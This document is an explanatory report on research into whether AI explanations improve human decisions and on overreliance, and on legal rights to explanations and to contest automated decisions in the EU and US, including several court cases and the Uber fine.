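Haag reports standardised effect sizes, which are the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The third column below converts the effect sizes into differences in accuracy, assuming a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The last column shows the share of the comparison group that the average person with explained AI would outperform if scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, this share would be 50%.

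| Explained AI compared with | Effect size | Gain in accuracy | Share outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.52 | 5.2 points | 70% |
| AI without explanations, all studies | 0.09 | 0.9 points | 54% |
| The same, low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 points | 52% |
| The same, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | 1.1 points | 54% |
| The same, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 points | 61% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the model's output. The most reliable studies found an effect of 0.05, which is not statistically significant. Studies were rated less reliable if, for example, they left many participants out of the analysis or did not describe how they assigned people to groups. These studies found larger benefits, so the true average is probably below 0.09.

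The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Five unusual results caused much of the variation between studies, and without them the average was 0.10. Explanations usually didn't help much, though they may in particular circumstances. Haag's analysis covers only the accuracy of decisions, so it doesn't show whether explanations save time or help people learn.

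Research on doctors shows a similar pattern. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not significant. Only eight of the studies in the review, or 15.7%, had a low risk of bias.

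Trials from 2026 have not changed this picture, partly because some are very small. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), eight clinicians in a kidney department were 10 points more accurate with an interpretable assistant than without AI. With so few participants, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The comparison also can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the predictions.

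*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction by showing participants the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, the share of correct answers was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, the share fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change that could be due to chance.

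### Can the pair beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was more accurate alone (effect size −0.23). Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

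What did matter was which partner was better. When people were more accurate than the model, the pairs on average beat both (0.46). When the model was more accurate, the pairs fell short of it (−0.54). One team of researchers used the same design for several tasks, with these results for two of them:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
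| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. Some arithmetic shows how good they have to be. For a yes-or-no decision, let a be the share of cases in which the model is right, s the share of its right outputs that the person follows, and o the share of its wrong outputs that the person overrules. The pair's accuracy is

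a × s + (1 − a) × o

This is higher than the model's own accuracy, a, only if

o / (1 − s) > a / (1 − a)

To improve on a model that is right 80% of the time, a person has to overrule its wrong outputs at more than 4 times the rate at which they overrule its right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so people now have to be much more discerning to improve on them.

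### More trust is not better judgement

Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong. An explanation can increase overreliance and still raise accuracy, because people who trust a good model more will usually be right more often. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who always followed the advice would have got a perfect score.

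A better test of explanations includes wrong outputs. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% considered it important that AI explains its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. There was no comparison group that saw the diagnoses without explanations, so we cannot tell whether the explanations caused this trust.

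In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a language model's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some links to sources, and some both. An explanation here means details that support the answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it.

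| What came with the answer | Participants right when the model was right | Participants right when the model was wrong | Overall, if the model were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74.2% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming people would treat a more accurate model the same way. Explanations made participants more likely to follow the model's answers, whether right or wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time, explanations would raise their accuracy by about 9 points, but they would be even more accurate if they accepted every answer without reading the explanations.

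Sources, in contrast, made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, even though participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Many participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source.

Participants also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or missing. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. One supported the claim about Brazil by giving the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. But the finding is plausible, because a reader can notice a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject.

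What distinguishes the explanations that help? The experiments point to four conditions, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Checking has to be cheaper than redoing the task

People may accept a wrong output because checking it takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. One group saw only the suggestion, and another also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

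The researchers varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward:

- The drawn path reduced overreliance in large mazes but not in small or medium ones. Small mazes are so easy to solve that the path saves hardly any effort.
- A path written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version.
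- People relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A simple formula expresses the idea. If an unnoticed mistake costs V and checking catches every mistake, checking is worth an effort of c only if

(1 − a) × V > c

If a model is right 80% of the time, a 50-cent reward for a correct answer justifies up to 10 cents' worth of effort to check the model's answer, and a 1-cent reward justifies almost none. If the model were right 99% of the time, even a 50-cent reward would justify only half a cent's worth of effort. People therefore have less reason to check a better model, unless checking also becomes easier.

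Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the output. They compare useful explanations to the solution of a hard puzzle, which may take hours to find but only seconds to check. To support this, they classified 29 results from earlier studies:

| Did the explanation allow checking? | Results | Pair beat both person and model |
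|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, pairs did just as well in this respect with only the model's output and its confidence. The successes included mazes, and factual questions for which the explanation was a passage containing the answer. The failures included attributions for predictions about loans, income and re-arrest. The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, and this may have influenced how they classified the unclear cases.

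They also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves an individual decision. The lender's attribution of +21 points for a late phone bill is perfectly faithful, but an officer can use it only to check whether the bill was really late, not whether this applicant will default.

Factory inspection is a practical task in which checking is easy. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 Siemens workers to each look for defects in 200 images of electronic products. All the workers saw a model's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw heat maps that marked the suspected defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

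The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates: the share of defects or lesions that people found, and the share of normal images that they correctly cleared. The second rate in this table follows from the other two figures:

| Who decided | Defects or lesions found | Normal images cleared | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 82.0% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
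| Workers, score and heat map | 93.0% | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory model alone | 92.9% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists, score only | 90.4% | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 90.4% | 77.2% | 83.8% |
| X-ray model alone | 71.4% | 93.0% | 82.2% |

Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong outputs and 1.4% of its right ones. Without heat maps, the figures were 86.4% and 6.5%. Workers could compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product. The heat maps did not slow the work, which took about five seconds per image.

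The radiologists' improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. With heat maps, they overruled fewer of the model's correct outputs (17.9% instead of 27.6%), but also fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). A heat map shows a radiologist where to look, but deciding whether a shadow is a lesion still takes as much skill. Radiologists with heat maps found many more lesions than the model alone, but raised more than three times as many false alarms. That is an improvement only if missing a lesion is sufficiently worse than wrongly suspecting one.

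The evidence for this first condition is fairly strong, because researchers varied how much effort checking took in randomised experiments. Its main weakness is that the experiments used mazes, where a wrong path always exposed the mistake. An attribution for a loan decision does not reliably expose a mistake.

### The person has to know something that the model does not

If a model is already as accurate as the applicant's file allows, an officer who sees only the same file can't improve on it. An officer who can also phone the applicant may be able to. The officer can use the explanation to decide to ask about the late bill, but the improvement comes from the answer, which may reveal whether the applicant is ill or out of work.

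This condition fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that pairs of a person and a model succeed when the person is the better of the two. The finding is indirect evidence, though, because someone less accurate than a model overall may still recognise a few of the cases it gets wrong.

Relevant knowledge is also useless if people don't apply it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports. The participants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure and were right about 73% of the time without AI. The researchers then showed them predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from deliberately biased ones. The table shows how their accuracy changed:

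| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted the bones, whose density indicates age. Clinicians know that pneumonia affects the lungs, yet the heat maps did not reliably protect them from the model's errors. The difference between −11.3 and −9.1 points could be due to chance, although the experiment was too imprecise to rule out that the heat maps helped by several points.

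Noticing the bias would have solved only part of the problem. A heat map over the bones shows that the model has poor grounds for its prediction, but an 81-year-old patient may still have pneumonia. The clinician would have to ignore the model and make the diagnosis unaided, so the explanation did not make the output any easier to check.

In a study of skin diseases by Xu and colleagues, described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But experts can also trust themselves too much. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with advice from GPT-4 that was right in 80% of cases. The tutors rejected more of its wrong advice than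 the lay people did, but also more of its right advice. Overall, the tutors judged 71.2% of cases correctly and the lay people 74.7%, so both groups would have done better by accepting all of GPT-4's advice.

An explanation that only supports the output adds little to what people know. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 comment on each feature of a person's profile to support another model's prediction about the person's income or risk of reoffending. These comments did not significantly improve decisions, whether participants saw them all at once or one at a time. GPT-4 had to justify whatever the other model predicted, so it also produced supporting arguments for wrong predictions.

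Decisions improved and overreliance fell when software used a model of how people react to comments to choose which ones to show. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from steering people towards the right decision rather than from helping them judge the case.

The evidence for this second condition is moderate. Almost by definition, a person with no extra information can't improve on a model that makes the best use of the data. But none of these experiments randomly gave some participants extra information. Doing so would show how much people gain from it and whether explanations help them use it.

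### People have to find out when the model was right

Telling people the correct answer after each case, known as outcome feedback, could help them learn which explanations accompany mistakes. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only 10 of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review gave feedback in any version of the task. The typical experiment had one session of 30 cases and no practice. If the model were right 80% of the time, participants would see about six mistakes and, without feedback, never learn which cases they were.

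Berger and colleagues re-analysed the results according to whether people received explanations and feedback:

| What people received | Effect sizes | Pair compared with the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The −0.31 compares the pair with the better partner, not with people who saw no explanations, so it does not mean that explanations made people worse. The interval for the second result includes zero, so even pairs with feedback may have had no real advantage. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

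More importantly, this analysis compares different studies, and none of them varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen easier tasks or recruited more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other characteristics of the studies, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. That makes some other causes less likely, but only an experiment that assigns feedback at random can show that feedback makes explanations more useful.

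Feedback also has to be quick and accurate. A factory can test a rejected product at once, but a lender may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults. Loan officers never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Officers could practise on the files of past borrowers, but those files include only people the lender approved.

People can sometimes benefit from explanations without any feedback. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents had to predict the asking prices of apartments. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to a model without seeing its output. Before they started, a random group saw charts, based on SHAP, of how each feature usually affected the model's predictions. Overconfidence in the table is the agents' expected accuracy minus their actual accuracy:

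| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 43 points | 29 points |
| Predictions delegated to the model | 41% | 54% |
| Average error of the final predictions | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The charts made the agents less sure of themselves without making them significantly better at predicting prices. The agents handed more of the work to the model, which was sensible because few of their own predictions came within 10% of the actual price. If the model had learned misleading patterns, their loss of confidence could have done harm.

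A second experiment supported these findings. In it, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The benefit arose mainly when the model's logic differed from the participants' own. A lender could therefore use explanations to show its officers where their judgement may be weak, even if the explanations don't help them check a particular loan.

The evidence that feedback helps people use explanations of individual cases is promising but tentative, as it rests on 24 effect sizes. Feedback is clearly not necessary for every kind of benefit.

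### People need the time and authority to overrule the model

Explanations take time to read. In Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment, participants spent 6 to 7 seconds on a case when they saw only GPT-4's suggestion, and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw an explanation. The explanations did not make them significantly more accurate, and written reasons made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The Siemens heat maps show that a good explanation need not take longer, but an employer can't be sure of this without measuring it.

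Employers can also have people make a first decision before they see the AI's advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people then rely less on wrong outputs. However, this takes more effort, and measures against overreliance can make people reject good advice. The paper cites studies in which explanations that contrast possible answers reduced overreliance but made people ignore correct outputs more often.

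An explanation doesn't help someone who notices a mistake but lacks the authority to act on it. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person made the final decision. But an employee with the formal right to overrule a model may still be afraid to do so. If a borrower defaults, a loan officer who followed the model can blame it, but one who overruled it takes the blame.

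The lender's figures show how this can distort decisions. Its limit of 20% implies that a default is 4 times as costly as turning away a good customer, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. Suppose that fear of blame makes a default seem 20 times as bad as turning away a good customer to an officer who has overruled the model. The officer will approve a loan only if the risk of default is below 1 / (1 + 20), or 4.8%. The officer would therefore refuse an applicant with a late bill but no hardship, whose risk is 5%, even after the explanation has led the officer to ask the right question and the answer has shown that the model is wrong.

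This fourth condition rests more on argument than on experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that monetary rewards affect how carefully people check, but none of these studies varied how much authority people had or what happened to those who overruled a model. An employer could start by using its own records to compare how often staff overrule outputs that turn out to be wrong with how often they overrule outputs that turn out to be right.

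## Law, courts and interviews: what explanations do for people who challenge decisions

A loan officer who doubts a model may lack the authority to overrule it, and the refused applicant has even less power. To get a refusal reversed, the applicant has to learn that the lender used a model, obtain the reasons, see the data and reach a reviewer who can change the result. The reviewer then has to provide a remedy, such as a new decision. An explanation helps mainly with obtaining the reasons, and even a good one cannot make up for a failure at another step.

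### Learning that there was a decision

Some people never challenge a decision because they don't know there is anything to challenge. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on American states that used algorithms to make decisions about individuals. Some states failed to tell people about the decision, gave inadequate reasons or did not explain how to appeal. These people could have sued, but many did not know their rights or were put off by the cost and time.

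In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, according to *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026). Uber's software suspended drivers in Europe whom it flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority said that drivers got no warning and that nobody reviewed the decisions first. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law.

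The Dutch regulator's case against Uber began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed the ruling, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). A driver who lost an account in 2018 waited eight years for that ruling, and a fine doesn't restore an account or repay lost income.

Better explanations alone would not have solved the drivers' problem. If a driver had learned that the software suspected fraud because of a long detour, the driver could have gathered proof that the direct road was closed. That proof would have helped only if someone at Uber had been willing to look at it and able to reopen the account.

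### The right to reasons in Europe

Uber broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Article 22 bars companies from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person by automated processing alone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

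Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how it had assessed her, the company gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. But the score indicated very good credit. CK could not tell whether the company had used a different assessment for the refusal or given her wrong information.

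An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court recommended giving her her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

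The second court asked the Court of Justice what the law requires. Its answers were:

| Possible disclosure | Answer |
|---|---|
| A complex formula | Not enough, because most people could not understand it |
| A detailed description of every step | Not enough, because it is not concise |
| Which of the person's data the company used, and how | Required, in plain language |
| How far different data would have changed the result | A national court could find this sufficient |
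| Trade secrets and other people's data | The company must show them to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see |

The fourth row describes something very close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender in the earlier examples could write, "We estimated your risk of default at 35% because of a late phone bill. Without that bill on file, the estimate would have been 7.4% and we would have approved the loan." The letter is short and reveals little of commercial value. But the judgment does not oblige a lender whose model uses many features to mention the most useful changes. Huang and Grote point out that people could also use information about a model's uncertainty, even though it does not explain the decision.

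The Court of Justice also requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied". In machine-learning terms, the explanation must be faithful to the model. A language model's stated reason for its own decision would not meet this requirement unless someone had tested the reason and found it true of the model. If the score Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the company must also explain why.

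Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country may not decide every such case in advance. A regulator or judge has to see the secret and weigh the interests of both sides. This is a good way to check an explanation, since the official can compare it with the real calculation without making the calculation public, but the official needs the time and expertise to do so.

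More than five years after the first Austrian ruling, CK had established a right to an explanation, but not that she was creditworthy or that the operator had to give her a phone contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, notes that the Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

### When one company scores and another decides

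The phone operator refused CK, but Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score. Before 2023, Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it made no decision, and the operator could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

The Court of Justice dealt with this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a loan applicant whom a bank then turned down. The agency gave only a rough outline of its method and kept the weights secret. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The agency must then meet the requirements of Article 22 and provide the explanation.

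That gives the applicant somebody to ask, but whoever they ask may not be able to answer. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. For example, an employer that rents a language model may have only the text the model produced.

The rules also depend on how much a person contributes to the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one made without meaningful human involvement. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence, the decision is not automated, and the applicant loses the protection of Article 22. The decision still counts as automated if the officer approves whatever the model recommends, but an applicant cannot easily find out what the officer did.

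### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, partly fills this gap. Its *Article 86*, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person made the final choice. The systems include those used in recruitment, education and credit assessment. Someone who is significantly affected and considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

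The article applies only where no other EU law gives the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that it matters only for people who can't get an explanation under the GDPR. For a refused borrower, the position is roughly this:

| How the lender decided | Right to an explanation | Right to contest the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | GDPR | Yes, if the lender relied on a contract or consent |
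| A person who drew strongly on an agency's score | GDPR, from the agency | The same, against the agency |
| A person who weighed the score with other evidence | AI Act, Article 86 | None in Article 86 |

An applicant in the last row can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act. But the complaint is about a breach of the Act, such as missing human oversight, and the authority does not grant the loan by upholding it.

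BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that an explanation must at least let people recognise such breaches. BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain. It also cites a Court of Justice ruling that people need enough information to decide whether there is any point in going to court. This standard is useful because an explanation that leads someone to drop a hopeless case also helps them. BEUC warns that without official guidelines the right to explanation could become a formality.

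It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, moving the starting date of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in question. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Article 86 therefore falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which still stands in the consolidated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

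However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody can demand an explanation before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list in an annex that includes credit assessment, and that the legislators could have postponed the article but did not.

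A second provision gives the lender a stronger argument. The EU's Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this limit also applies to Article 86, so a lender that keeps its old model might never have to explain it under the Act. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The law firm COBALT notes that the Act does not define a significant change. Until a court rules on these questions, a refused applicant is safer relying on the GDPR wherever it applies.

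### Credit refusals in the United States

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not specific enough.

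The duty applies whether a person or a model decided, so the European arguments about human involvement don't arise. But the reasons can be very brief. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason and leave the applicant to guess whether it was too short.

The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfall. With invented numbers, the two methods can produce different answers:

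| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 35 |

Payment history is the main reason when the applicant is compared with all applicants, with a shortfall of 15 points against 10 for income, but income is the main reason when the comparison is with those who just passed, with a shortfall of 15 points against 8 for payment history. Feature attributions also depend on a reference point. The choice of reference point does little harm if the notice lists both factors. But the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender that uses 20 factors will leave most of them out, and the reference point affects which ones.

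The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It told lenders that using a complicated model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders could not tick a reason on the official sample form if it did not reflect the real one.

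Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars (2025), an accounting firm, lists the second among the 67 documents that the Bureau withdrew that day. According to Krieg DeVault, a law firm, the Bureau reasoned that guidance going beyond the law should not stand, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance.

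The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lawyer can still argue that the circulars' interpretations are correct, but a lender can now reply that the regulator no longer endorses them.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps people correct wrong records. If a lender bases a refusal on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency normally has to investigate within 30 days. With the reason for the refusal and access to the file, an applicant can challenge a wrongly reported phone bill. Someone whose file is correct but whose circumstances are unusual has no comparable right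 to have a person reconsider the decision.

### Two cases that turned on data and code

When the software is at fault, the applicant's own file may not be enough to show it. In 2016 Arkansas began to use an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgement, to decide how many hours of home care it would pay for. Colin Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. Her care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

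Several people sued, which let their lawyer question those responsible about how the system worked. It emerged that the software company had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for problems with diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and in most cases reduced their hours. The data also contained strange entries, such as one assessor's record that a person had no foot problems because the foot had been amputated.

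An ordinary explanation would have exposed some of these errors more easily than others:

| Error | What a feature attribution would have shown | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Amputation recorded as "no foot problems" | Fewer hours because of that entry | The patient |
| Diabetes missing from the software | Nothing, because the software did not use it | Someone who knew that it should count |
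| Cerebral palsy handled incorrectly | A score that was too low or missing | Someone who knew the correct rules |

People could discover that the software was wrong only by comparing it with the algorithm the state had meant to use. A patient could have noticed that diabetes was missing from the list of reasons, but might well have assumed the omission was intentional.

The errors showed how much was at stake, but the patients won because of how the state had introduced the algorithm. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the system because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice before adopting it. A judge struck down the rule in 2018.

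Teachers in Houston sued their school district over scores they could not check. The district rated teachers by how far their students' test results were above or below what was predicted, and used these scores in decisions about dismissal. A private company calculated the scores and kept its methods secret. During the lawsuit, the teachers' expert got much more access to the computer code than any teacher would have had, but still could not reproduce the scores.

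A federal judge ruled in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. The judge allowed this claim to go to trial but rejected several others. The judge explained that the company could keep its trade secrets, but that a court could stop the district from basing dismissals on them. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

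The lawsuit showed that nobody outside the company could have found out whether a teacher's score was wrong, though it did not prove that any particular score was. A teacher could easily have understood an explanation such as "your students gained three points less than predicted", but would still have had no way to tell whether the prediction was right.

Even a proven mistake would have been difficult to correct. Each score depended on the results of other teachers' students, so the district had told teachers that it could not change one score without recalculating them all. That would have been expensive and might have changed everybody else's ratings. The lender can correct a mistake much more easily, because rerunning its model on one applicant's file affects nobody else. An organisation that expects challenges should therefore check before buying a system whether it can correct one person's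 result without recalculating everyone else's.

### Reaching a reviewer who can change the result

Under the GDPR, people can demand human intervention, but the regulation contains few details about how this should work. Lyons and colleagues report that guidance suggests an internal review by the company that made the decision. They cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who doubts that a company will provide a fair process when its interests differ from the complainant's.

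Lyons and colleagues also discuss Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about platforms that used both software and human moderators to remove content. Some platforms had no appeal process. Many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble. They often got no instructions for starting an appeal, and some complained that they never got an answer. A clear explanation of why a post had broken the rules would not have helped these users reach anyone.

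A study of 65 responses to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics found that respondents disagreed about what contesting a decision should involve, but saw it as a protection for individuals. They also thought challenges to algorithmic decisions needed the same processes as challenges to human decisions. Most of the responses came from companies and academics, so they are better evidence of what organisations expect than of what refused applicants want.

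For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held five three-hour workshops with 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law. In each case they had to choose between systems that differed in accuracy and in how well people could understand, appeal or oversee the decisions.

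Participants expected AI to apply fixed criteria well but to be largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They wanted what the researchers call negotiability, which means being able to go beyond the formal criteria and find a way around the system. The applicant whose phone bill was late only because a bank card had expired needs this. An explanation can show that the late bill is the obstacle, but only a person allowed to consider facts outside the file can excuse it.

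The participants discussed hypothetical cases, and Woodruff and colleagues caution that people might react differently to decisions in their own lives. Participants also had less reason to consider the drawbacks of letting officers make exceptions. Confident and well-connected applicants may get more exceptions, and decisions may become less consistent. Reviewers should record the reason for each exception so that others can compare how different groups fare.

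Explanations probably matter more in some settings than in others. Woodruff and colleagues cite an earlier British study in which members of the public ranked accuracy above explainability in healthcare, but not in the other situations they considered. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a job applicant may have no independent way to judge whether the decision was right and so depends more on the reasons.

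### Feeling fairly treated and getting a correction

Researchers have more often studied whether explanations make people feel fairly treated than whether they help people win a challenge. People care about how an organisation treats them as well as about the result, but a company could make them feel fairly treated with a polite appeal process that never reverses a decision.

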